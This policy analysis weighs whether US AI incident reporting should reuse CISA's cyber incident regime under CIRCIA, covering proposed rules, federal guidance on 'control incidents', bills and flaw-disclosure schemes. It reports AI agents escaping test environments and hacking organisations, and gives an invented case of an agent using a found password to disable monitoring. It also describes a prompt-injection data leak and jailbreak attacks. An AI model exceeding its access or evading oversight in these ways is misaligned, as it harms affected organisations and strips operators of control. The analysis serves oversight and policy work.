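# Should AI incident reporting build on existing US cyber incident reporting regimes?

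## How US cyber incident reporting works, and how an AI incident differs

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm. The United States has no general federal duty to report one. It has nearly finished creating a duty to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps defend government and private networks, and policymakers now have to decide whether AI reporting should build on that system or have its own. The question became urgent in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations (Johnson 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Many of the companies' own researchers thought hundreds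 or even thousands of similar escapes were possible. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model filed visa applications on a live State Department website. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public heard of such events only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta 2026) observed that the companies still mostly decide how, when and what to report.

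### What CIRCIA requires

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires CISA to write mandatory reporting rules. Previously, the government relied on voluntary cooperation. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the change to the attacks on SolarWinds, whose tampered software updates let intruders into government networks, and Colonial Pipeline, a fuel supplier that shut its pipeline after a ransomware attack. Congress set the deadlines and legal protections in the Act, but left CISA to decide which organisations must report and which incidents are serious enough. So far, CISA has publicly addressed those questions only in a proposed rule, published in the Federal Register in April 2024.

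An organisation that must report is called a "covered entity". It must belong to one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy, water, health care, finance and information technology, and meet CISA's criteria. Under the 2024 proposal, an organisation meets the criteria if it is larger than the Small Business Administration's limit for a small business in its industry. An organisation of any size also meets them if it does something on a list for its sector, such as running a hospital with at least 100 beds or supplying information technology to the federal government. CISA estimated that about 316,000 organisations would qualify.

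No criterion is specific to AI developers. A large developer would probably qualify by size if it counts as part of the information technology sector, and a smaller one might qualify because it sells to federal agencies. Both routes could still change. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises rulemakings, CISA has since asked for comments on whether to keep the size test and whether to write specific criteria for cloud providers and for firms that manage other firms' computing.

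A covered entity has 72 hours to report a covered cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, according to Covington's *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead* (2026). The 72 hours start when the entity reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, so it cannot wait for its investigation to finish. It must send supplemental reports as it learns substantial new facts, until it tells CISA that the incident is over and resolved.

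CIRCIA requires the entity that *experiences* an incident to report it. If a developer's AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital must report the break-in. CIRCIA does not require the developer to report it, even though the developer holds the logs that would explain what happened.

The contents of a report also suit a break-in. The victim describes the affected systems, the dates, the unauthorised access and its effect on operations. It lists the weaknesses the intruder exploited, the defences in place, the intruder's techniques, the kinds of information exposed, and whatever it knows about who was responsible. If it paid a ransom, it adds the demand, the amount, the date and the payment instructions. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA has meanwhile expanded its existing incident form with detail from MITRE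 ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The statutory list has no item for an AI agent's instructions, its model version or the record of its reasoning, which are probably the first things an investigator of a runaway agent would want.

Congress gave reporters a good deal of legal cover in return:

- Reports are exempt from disclosure under the federal Freedom of Information Act and its state equivalents, and an entity that reports does not thereby waive legal privilege.
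- Federal, state and local regulators may not take enforcement action on the basis of information they obtained solely through a report. There is an exception where a regulator lets companies file with CISA to satisfy its own reporting rule.
- Nobody can sue an entity for the act of reporting. Courts may not admit the report as evidence, and opponents in a lawsuit cannot demand it or the drafts that went into it.

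This amounts to a limited safe harbour, a promise that an organisation which reports in good faith will escape some penalties or legal uses of the report. The protection covers only the report, so a patient whose records leaked can still sue the hospital, and the hospital's ordinary logs and emails remain open to discovery. Prosecutors can also use a report to pursue the crime it describes. Congress extended the same protections to organisations that report voluntarily, which will matter for any proposal to send AI incidents through CISA before a law requires it.

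CISA's enforcement powers are modest and escalate in steps. If it believes that a covered entity has failed to make a required report, it can request information. If it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours, it can issue a subpoena. If the entity ignores the subpoena, CISA can refer the case to the Attorney General, who can bring a civil action, and a court can then punish continued refusal as contempt. The Act contains no schedule of fines. The stronger incentive to report is probably that CISA may pass what it learns through a subpoena to regulators and prosecutors, so an entity that waits to be subpoenaed loses much of the protection that a prompt report would have given it.

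### What counts as a cyber incident

Congress took CIRCIA's definition of a cyber incident from the Homeland Security Act, but left out events that only *imminently* jeopardise a system. Under CIRCIA, a cyber incident is an event that actually jeopardises an information system, or the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information on it, "without lawful authority". Information is confidential if only the right people can read it, has integrity if nobody has tampered with it, and is available if it is there when someone needs it.

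Only a "substantial" cyber incident triggers a report. In the 2024 proposal, CISA would treat an incident as substantial if it leads to any one of four effects:

1. a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the covered entity's systems or network;
2. a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operational systems and processes;
3. a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods and services;
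4. unauthorised access to its systems or non-public information through a compromised cloud provider, managed service provider, other data host or supply chain.

CISA wrote that an incident with any of the first three effects counts "regardless of cause". Its examples of causes include ransomware, denial-of-service attacks and newly discovered software flaws. It excluded break-ins done in good faith at the system owner's request, such as those by hired penetration testers. It also gave examples of events too small to report, such as a brief outage of a public website.

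The phrase "without lawful authority" is easy to apply to an intruder but much harder to apply to an AI agent, because an agent usually works with access that its operator gave it. Suppose a utility lets an agent tidy up its billing database and the agent deletes the database. The utility has suffered a disruption, but it is unclear whether the agent acted without lawful authority. One can argue that the agent's authority ended where its task ended, or that the utility gave it permission to delete records and got a bad result, as it might from a careless employee. CISA's proposed text does not define the phrase, so both readings are open. The doubt mostly disappears when an agent enters a stranger's system, since the stranger authorised nothing.

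### Where the rule stands

CIRCIA required a final rule by October 2025, but CISA missed that date. The timetable slipped to May 2026 after a version of the rule met an industry backlash, according to The Record's *CISA official says CIRCIA cyber reporting update is 'weeks' away*. The common complaints, listed in the law firm Wiley's client alert *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), were that the rule covered too many companies, used a definition so loose that it would flood CISA with minor reports, demanded too much sensitive information from victims, and did too little to harmonise reporting rules. Harmonisation means aligning the definitions, deadlines and forms of different rules so that a company does not have to describe one event several times.

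CISA responded with online town halls in March and April 2026. Its published schedule (CISA, 2026) listed two general sessions and a single session shared by defence contractors and the information technology sector, where AI developers would most naturally fit. In July the administration named September as the new target. Late that month the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements (quoted in Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026).

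The final rule reached the White House budget office on 1 October, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026), and was still awaiting review when Mascellino wrote on 10 November. The government does not normally release a rule's text during this review, so outsiders cannot tell how much CISA has changed its 2024 proposal or whether the final version mentions AI. The proposal defined no terms concerning AI.

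CIRCIA's reporting requirements don't apply to anyone until the rule takes effect. Federal civilian agencies already report incidents to CISA under a separate information security law, and since 2021 the Transportation Security Administration has required certain pipeline and rail operators to do the same. For most other companies, reporting to CISA is voluntary.

### Four events that people call AI incidents

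Much of the disagreement about AI reporting arises because people use "AI incident" for events that have little in common. Four invented examples show how widely these events vary.

In an attack *on* an AI system, an intruder might corrupt the data used by a hospital's triage model so that it sends urgent patients to the back of the queue. In an attack *with* AI, a criminal gang might have a coding agent write ransomware and run it against a water company. A control incident has no attacker. For example, a company asks an agent to speed up its stock-keeping software, and the agent finds an administrator's password in a log file and uses it to switch off monitoring that slows the software down. In a harmful error, a chatbot might tell a parent to give a child ten times the safe dose of a medicine.

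CIRCIA handles the two attacks reasonably well. Each has an intruder and a victim, and the victim's duty to report doesn't depend on the attacker's tools. CIRCIA doesn't cover the dosing error at all, because nobody gained access to anything, every computer worked as designed, and the error harmed a child, not an information system. The agent with the borrowed password is the difficult case, and it most resembles what happened in the summer of 2026.

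Another distinction is how far an event has gone. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but could foreseeably have done so. Suppose an engineer sets up a test environment with a badly configured gateway to the internet. The gateway is a vulnerability from the start. If an agent finds it and starts sending traffic, but a monitor stops the agent before anything gets out, the company has had a near miss. If the agent reaches an outside server, the company has had an incident. CIRCIA requires a report only for an incident, and only if the effects are substantial. Security researchers and vendors handle vulnerabilities through other channels, usually by telling the maker privately so that it can issue a fix before attackers learn of the flaw.

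### The October 2026 guidance on control incidents

On 16 October 2026, the federal government gave control incidents their own definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, wrote the document. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the term the administration now prefers for AI. The document contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The last three concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government, and sharing information publicly.

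Under the agencies' definition, a control incident occurs when an agent does something significant that nobody instructed it to do, and so undermines its operator's limits or the operator's ability to oversee it. The limits can be implicit, so the operator need not have foreseen and forbidden the particular action. The action can happen during development, testing or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company.

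In a footnote, the agencies distinguish a control incident, where the AI system is the source of the trouble, from a cybersecurity incident, where a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being directed to. But a control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' other examples include an agent that moves physical machinery in unauthorised ways, contacts outsiders without permission or makes unauthorised payments.

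The agencies do not regard prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them. The agencies count the resulting behaviour as instructed, because an adversary directed it. They say the same of a model in which someone has deliberately planted a backdoor. The distinction is sensible in principle, because a company fixes a hijacked agent differently from one that misbehaves on its own. In practice, investigators may not know the cause for days or weeks, and they cannot reliably label the incident until they do. A victim reporting under CIRCIA would rarely face that problem, because CISA's proposal mostly disregards cause.

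The treatment of near misses also differs. NIST, NSA and CISA define near misses alongside control incidents and advise companies to set criteria and severity scores for both, because near misses can reveal gaps in controls. Congress removed near misses from CIRCIA when it dropped the word "imminently".

In a footnote, the agencies' guidance quotes a definition of "cybersecurity incident" from the law on federal agencies' own information security, not from CIRCIA. Both definitions contain the words "without lawful authority", but the quoted one also covers violations of security policies and acceptable use policies. An agent that broke its operator's rules would often meet that part of the definition, with no need to settle whether it had lawful authority. CIRCIA's definition has no equivalent, so the same agent might cause a "cybersecurity incident" under the quoted definition but no cyber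 incident under CIRCIA.

The new category is also loosely defined. The agencies leave severity scores to future work, so "significant" has no threshold comparable to CISA's four effects. In its press release on the guidance, NSA (2026) described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, which seems narrower than the guidance's definition, since that includes events with no outside effect. The release's three examples (unsanctioned network activity, data theft and system compromise) are all cyber events, so a company that read only the release could reasonably conclude that a control incident is a kind of hack.

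The agencies do build on cyber practice for responding to incidents, though not for defining them. They tie many of the recommendations to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its guide to incident response. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists an update to the guide among the next tasks, along with new resources for model developers and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users. The bulletin covers both attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

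### What the federal government asks of AI developers

None of this guidance is binding. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (September 2026), Merken and Scarcella found no single federal law aimed specifically at developers of highly capable AI, and no broad duty on them to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour.

In October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force demanded that AI developers immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). Some coverage called this a mandatory regime. *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), from the news aggregator AiSeek, did so but also noted that the administration had specified no penalties or enforcement process.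 The demand is not a statute or regulation, and it is hard to see what would happen to a company that quietly ignored it. Large developers do have other reasons to comply, since they want federal contracts and the administration's goodwill.

The task force held its first formal meeting within days. There, according to Hoefer, it assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out how AI companies should alert the government to hacks, breaches and similar events. A defence official is therefore designing the reporting process, not CISA, although CISA co-wrote the guidance that came out the day after the meeting. Michael's choice between using CISA's channels and setting up new ones is in effect a choice about whether to build on the cyber regime.

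In November the task force reportedly urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. The source is Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's website, so the claim deserves caution. If it is accurate, the administration wants to give AI companies something like the protection from regulators that CIRCIA gives covered entities, but without legislation. The advice would restrain only the agencies that followed it, so a state attorney general or a private plaintiff could still seek a company's incident report and try to use it in court, which CIRCIA forbids for the reports it covers.

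## The case for using the cyber reporting channels

The argument for sending AI incident reports through the cyber system is mostly practical. CISA already has a reporting portal, analysts who read the reports, contacts across industry and legal protections for companies that report incidents. Many AI incidents are also cyber incidents, as the break-ins of summer 2026 were. If AI incidents had a separate reporting system, a company in the middle of a crisis would have to report the same event to two agencies, probably by different deadlines.

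Hardly anyone argues for all of this at once. CISA officials argue for pooling reports. Mascellino quotes Chris Butera, the acting head of the agency's cybersecurity division, as saying that "one organization's detection is another's protection". If five companies report strange break-ins to the same analysts, the analysts may notice that a single culprit is behind them, and that should also hold if the culprit is an AI agent. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, wants CISA to lead on cyber threats to the AI industry. Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives, wants one federal portal, but argued for it in comments on CIRCIA. Some academics want to copy the way security researchers disclose software flaws, which need not involve CISA.

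### What CISA already offers AI companies

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) is voluntary guidance on how AI developers, suppliers and users can tell the agency about security problems. Reporting runs through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with private companies. A developer that finds an intruder has poisoned its training data, for example, can email a completed checklist to JCDC, or file through CISA's encrypted web form and alert its JCDC contact. CISA staff triage the report, check it, combine it with other information and remove identifying details. They may go back to partners for more analysis. They then decide how to respond, for example by warning other victims, sharing ways to detect the attack, disrupting the attacker's infrastructure or publishing what they have learned. A colour marking on the report limits how widely they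 may share it.

The checklist suits AI better than CIRCIA's list of report contents does. It has entries for the model's name, version and architecture, any agent platform, the outside systems the model could reach, and the prompt that made an attack work. So CISA can write good questions about AI. But most of the checklist is written for incidents with an attacker, and it has no entry for the instructions an operator gave an agent. The playbook also excludes AI safety risks, meaning risks to life, health, property or the environment, which CISA expects companies to handle through their own procedures.

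The legal protection is narrow too. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", roughly the technical signs of an attack and the means of stopping it. The Act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. Banks, utilities and other industries want its liability protections extended through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). CIRCIA also protects voluntary reports, but only those about cyber incidents and ransom payments. A developer whose agent made unauthorised payments without hacking anyone probably couldn't rely on either law.

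CISA revised its general incident form in November 2026. The form asks organisations whether malicious software, trickery, hacking or an insider threat played a part. None of these categories is specific to AI, and an AI agent that misused its own access would fit best, though awkwardly, under insider threat. But the form is quick to complete, with an official estimate of 30 minutes including the time to gather information, and organisations can file it without signing in (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*).

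President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, or AI-ISAC. An ISAC is a body through which companies exchange warnings with one another and with the government. Existing ISACs each serve an industry, so this would be the first for a technology. Early in 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, told reporters that a draft memo was circulating among agencies but there was no timeline, according to Cybersecurity Dive. He wanted to get the design right so that the industry would not feel the need for "a separate, parallel group" later. In July 2026 the White House announced a group that seems to cover much of the AI-ISAC's job, since AI developers and essential services would use it to share information about vulnerabilities, as reported in Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity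 Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

In the same Action Plan, the administration told CISA to update its existing incident response procedures for civilian agencies, the *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), to cover AI systems. The update would also require agencies' security chiefs to consult their chief AI officers. The playbooks govern federal agencies' own systems, so the changes would put no duty on private developers.

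Nearly all of this is information sharing. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes sharing, a continuous exchange in several directions, from reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority. CISA has a well-developed way for AI companies to share information voluntarily, but it has no power to require them to report a control incident, and improving its reporting form would not change that.

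### Bills linking AI to cyber databases and agencies

Congress has considered adding AI weaknesses to the catalogues that security staff already use, which would be a more modest way to build on the cyber system. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known flaw a unique number. MITRE, a nonprofit, runs the list with money from CISA. NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds severity scores and details of the affected products to the CVE entries.

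Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure AI Act in May 2024, but it never left committee. The bill would have had NIST adapt the NVD to AI security vulnerabilities and build a public database of AI security and safety incidents from voluntary reports. CISA would have adapted the CVE programme to AI security vulnerabilities or developed another process for them.

That September, Representatives Deborah Ross, Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer introduced the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, which covered the NVD but not the CVE list. If funded, NIST would have agreed on common definitions, identified which AI vulnerabilities the NVD could not handle, and started adding the rest. It would also have studied whether to track AI incidents. The House science committee approved the bill within days, but the full House never voted on it, and both bills lapsed in January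 2025. NIST was also struggling with a large backlog of ordinary NVD entries at the time, which made it a poor time to add a new category.

A July 2026 U.S. Senate bill, published on Senator Warner's website, defines exploitable weaknesses in AI systems broadly enough to include problems that people usually call AI safety issues. The definition covers data poisoning, model theft, and attacks that circumvent a model's safety or alignment mechanisms, so a jailbreak would count. But a third party must be able to exploit the weakness, which excludes cases where a model misbehaves with no attacker involved.

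Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in the House on 25 June 2026. The bill would require developers of frontier models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovery, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Commerce would decide which models to cover, set the thresholds after consulting developers, and tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours. The bill had not become law by September, when Merken and Scarcella found no federal statute of this kind. It would also bypass CISA by sending the reports to Commerce, the department that contains NIST.

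In November a bipartisan group proposed a bill to create a cyber and AI review board. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the bill also aims to set safeguards for federal AI agents and bring about closer coordination between CISA and technology providers. None of these three measures itself requires anyone to report incidents. A review board normally investigates after an incident, as the Cyber Safety Review Board did until the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) dismissed its members in January 2025, so someone else has to report the incident first. The bill was still a proposal in mid-November.

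### Disclosing AI flaws like software vulnerabilities

The catalogues depend on a routine called coordinated disclosure, which security researchers have refined over decades:

1. A researcher finds a weakness and works out how to reproduce it.
2. The researcher reports it privately to the vendor, or to a coordinator such as CISA if the vendor doesn't answer or several vendors have the same problem.
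3. The vendor, or another body that the CVE programme has authorised, assigns a CVE number, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw.
4. The vendor develops a fix, often against a deadline of about 90 days.
5. The vendor and the researcher publish the details, and users install the fix.

Some AI flaws already go through this process. In June 2025 Microsoft published a CVE entry for a vulnerability in its 365 Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that could make the assistant leak the recipient's company data without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. It resembled a conventional data leak closely enough for the existing system to handle it.

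Two groups of researchers want to extend the routine to AI flaws in general, meaning any reproducible unsafe or wrong behaviour by a system. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman, Ruth Appel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard flaw report, disclosure programmes at every large developer, and a coordination centre to pass each report to all the companies it might concern. It also proposes a safe harbour, so that developers cannot sue or ban researchers for testing their models in good faith.

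*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, 2024) focuses on how to decide what counts as a flaw. Under its scheme, the developer publishes an extended "model card", a document describing the model's purpose and expected behaviour. Outsiders report departures from it, software helps to verify the reports, and an independent panel settles disputes. In August 2024, 495 hackers tried a version of this scheme on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor and colleagues, 2024) describes how a panel from the vendor's side awarded bounties to people who showed that the model's documentation needed changing.

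Critics reply that models are too unlike ordinary software. The same prompt may fail once in fifty attempts, so a vendor testing it may see nothing wrong. Flaws also often have no clean patch. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT, when told to repeat a word forever, eventually printed text memorised from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. A company can easily block that prompt, but the memorised text stays in the model and another prompt may bring it out. Flaws also recur across models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Andy Zou, Zifan Wang, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports that many strings of text computed to break the safety training of small open models also worked on the leading commercial chatbots.

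The randomness is the easiest of these to deal with, since a report can give a failure rate. If a flaw appears in 2% of attempts, a vendor who makes ten independent attempts has about an 82% chance of missing it, but one who makes a hundred has only about a 13% chance. A useful report therefore has to include the number of trials and the settings. Security teams have also handled flaws that affect many vendors and can't be fully patched. Spectre, a weakness in processor design that became public in 2018, affected chips from Intel, AMD and Arm. The vendors could reduce the risk with software but could not remove the flaw from chips already sold. Even so, Spectre received CVE numbers and the vendors coordinated with each other.

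This answer seems good for the disclosure routine but weaker for the catalogue. The CVE programme generally gives two flaws separate numbers if a vendor could fix each on its own. If a jailbreak works in a thousand phrasings, there may be no independent fixes to count, so the catalogue could end up with one entry for it or a thousand. Even a perfect catalogue would record only weaknesses, so the government would not learn from it that an agent had broken into a hospital the previous night.

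### How much another report would cost

Companies have good reason to complain about duplicate reports. Business Roundtable cited a federal count of 52 cyber incident reporting requirements, in force or proposed, across 22 agencies. In July 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies, but that figure covers every kind of security rule. The consultant Patrick Miller notes in Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* that only two of the 19 regulations GAO attributed to energy require incident reports.

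GAO also held a panel in July with six industry representatives, two each from energy, finance and health care. Some finance participants described reporting one incident to the credit union regulator within 72 hours, to CISA within 24 to 72 hours under the proposed CIRCIA rule, and to the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days. Each rule had its own definition of a reportable event. Energy participants named eight federal rules they considered duplicative or conflicting. Miller warns against reading too much into this, because when GAO refers to "a few" participants, it means one or two. But electricity, gas, oil and water groups had made much the same complaint at CISA's town halls in June.

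The electricity industry's record suggests that filing reports is a small part of the burden. Its main reporting standard produced sixteen reports in four years, and none of them reached the threshold for a reportable incident. The larger burden is probably working out, during an attack, which rules apply. Power companies can also file those reports on a Department of Energy form, so one form can serve two regimes without much trouble.

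People who cite these figures may want different things. Some want a shared channel and would presumably accept a new AI duty if the report went through the same portal. Others want as few new duties as possible. Business Roundtable asked for both the portal and a much narrower CIRCIA. It wanted CISA to exempt good-faith mistakes, such as an employee's technical error that causes a brief outage. A company could argue that this exemption also covers an error by its AI agent. Business Roundtable also wanted no reports on vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited, and suggested dropping the size test, which is the most likely way for a large AI developer to qualify as a covered entity. With all of those changes, the shared portal would receive very few AI reports.

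House Democrats have signalled that they will investigate AI companies and push for new rules after the summer's hacks, while Republicans complain that the government isn't enforcing existing law, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026). The Republican complaint has limited force on incident reporting, because developers have no general federal duty to report incidents.

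The White House task force appears to be considering cyber and AI reporting together. On 12 November it discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, as well as standards for AI developers' own safety incident reports. *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026) relays a Reuters story about these discussions and mentions no decision on either issue.

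### Whether CISA is ready

CISA's reporting system is only partly ready for AI. Its portal works and companies use it, but the mandatory reporting rule under CIRCIA is more than a year late. A lapse in DHS funding prevented CISA from holding town halls on CIRCIA in March and April 2026 as scheduled. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine expected the rule to slip as a result (*CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules*, 2026). CISA held four sessions in mid-June instead.

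CISA is also short of staff. In September it had hundreds of critical vacancies and an acting director, and was preparing to bring in about 250 employees to rebuild core teams (Geller 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). The White House has left CISA out of public discussions of the AI task force. Experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller 2026) thought the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. Their view supports the argument that CISA's contacts are valuable, but the White House's omission of CISA suggests that the administration doesn't see it as the natural agency to handle AI.

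The cyber channels should be able to handle the number of AI incident reports. In 2024 CISA estimated that CIRCIA would bring in about 210,000 reports by 2033, though it acknowledged "a great deal of uncertainty", and a few dozen frontier developers would add little to that. Staff who can work out from an agent's logs why it acted as it did are scarcer, but a new agency would have to hire the same people and also write its rules from scratch. CIRCIA became law in March 2022 and still has no final rule, so a new statute would likely take several years to put into effect. Reopening the CIRCIA rule to add AI would probably cause delay too.

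### Making AI a critical infrastructure sector

Designating AI as critical infrastructure would bring AI developers more firmly under CIRCIA without a new reporting law. In an August 2026 report, Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the government to do this, with CISA as the lead agency for cyber threats. The proposed sector would include frontier models, data centres and chips (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the report, favours CISA because it already manages eight sectors and is used to handling problems that cross between them.

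The benefits Johnson lists are federal services, often free, such as threat intelligence and help with incident response. Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector could also bring a reporting duty. CIRCIA takes its list of sectors from a 2013 presidential directive, which lets the Secretary of Homeland Security approve changes. If AI were added, a large developer would meet CISA's proposed size test and become a covered entity. Smaller developers would qualify only if CISA wrote criteria for the new sector or if they met another sector's criteria. For companies already in the information technology sector, designation would mostly remove doubt about whether they are covered.

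Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, told Johnson that he expects frontier models to count as critical infrastructure one day, whether in a new sector or an existing one. He also predicted that agencies would fight over which one leads, because Commerce and the Treasury have taken prominent roles in AI under this administration.

Even if CISA succeeded in designating AI developers, a large gap would remain, because designation changes who must report but not which events they must report. A developer might have to tell CISA about an agent that acted "without lawful authority" and wrecked the developer's own systems, but it would still have no duty to report an agent that broke into someone else's systems. Congress would have to create that duty, whichever agency received the reports.

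## The case for a separate AI incident reporting system

If Congress has to create a new reporting duty anyway, it doesn't have to model it on CIRCIA. Supporters of a separate system argue that cyber reporting focuses on intruders and compromised computers, while many AI harms involve neither. They also argue that learning much from AI failures requires facts that a cyber form has no place for, such as who was hurt, how much staff relied on the model and what data it was trained on.

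*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary security reporting assumes a malicious actor exploits a weakness in a system and harms its operator. When a model misjudges a loan application or a patient, there is no malicious actor, and the operator is closer to being the culprit than the victim. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) similarly distinguishes between security, which protects an AI system from outsiders, and safety, which keeps the system from harming them. Security teams are also cautious about sharing details of unfixed weaknesses, whereas sharing details of a safety hazard mostly helps other companies avoid it.

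Security and safety incidents can overlap. Wei and Heim acknowledge that a jailbreak leading to property damage is both. They leave open whether the two kinds of incident need separate systems or one system that sorts the reports.

### CSET's hybrid system

The most detailed American proposal comes from two reports by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In the first, Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose three channels side by side:

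- **Mandatory reporting.** Organisations that build or run AI systems must report certain incidents.
- **Voluntary reporting.** The same organisations can report incidents that the mandate doesn't cover.
- **Citizen reporting.** Members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups can report harms they experience or discover.

Every report would go to an independent outside body, such as a government agency or a professional association.

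The framework would also be "federated", by which CSET means that one central authority sets minimum requirements and other bodies adapt them. A health regulator could add questions about diagnoses and a road safety regulator could add questions about the weather, but both would record the basic facts in the same way. Without those shared facts, nobody could combine the reports to see trends. For example, more than half the US states adopted mandatory hospital reporting based on a national list of serious medical events, but many changed the list, so researchers struggle to assemble a national picture.

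CSET's main evidence for a mandate also comes from hospitals. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003. Over roughly the same period, a national voluntary system run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, received 176 reports from the state. Differences in scope weaken the comparison, because the Joint Commission's system is for events that cause death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, while New York's number covers adverse events more broadly. A second voluntary system, run by a federal health agency, had only 103 registered providers in a country with 6,129 hospitals, and the agency warned against using its data to estimate how often errors occur.

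Dixon and Frase also cite New York, which used its reports to write new protocols in 2001 for preventing surgery on the wrong patient or body part. Such errors fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, which is encouraging, though numbers this small could fall by chance.

CSET borrows a good deal from cyber reporting. It treats the shift from voluntary guidance to mandates like CIRCIA as a precedent for AI, and it approves of the clear instructions on what to disclose and by when. It also praises the technical detail in CVE entries and the common zero-to-ten score that security staff use to rate a vulnerability's severity.

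But CSET would base reporting on harm to people, property, rights or infrastructure rather than on a compromised computer. It also opposes letting each agency write its own AI rules. The National AI Advisory Committee, which advised the White House, had recommended sending the most serious AI incidents to existing regulators. Dixon and Frase object that incidents involving general-purpose AI would fall into gaps between those regulators' jurisdictions, and that the committee left out less tangible harms such as discrimination. They would also add an independent investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which finds the causes of crashes and recommends changes but can't impose them.

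### What a mandatory report would contain

The second report, *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), lists nine components that a mandatory incident report should have. Dixon and Frase compiled the list from existing AI databases and frameworks and from reporting systems in transport, health care and cybersecurity, including CISA's incident form.

The mandate would cover incidents and near misses but not hazards, which are unsafe conditions that haven't yet led to an event. For example, a company that releases an untested AI system has created a hazard. CSET would leave hazards to voluntary reporting so that they don't overwhelm the reporting system.

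A hypothetical incident shows how the list would work. A hospital buys a model that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The developer trained it mostly on younger adults, so it relies heavily on fever as a sign of serious infection. Older patients with serious infections often have no fever, so the model puts them near the back of the queue. In six weeks, 30 patients over 75 wait hours too long, and two of them die.

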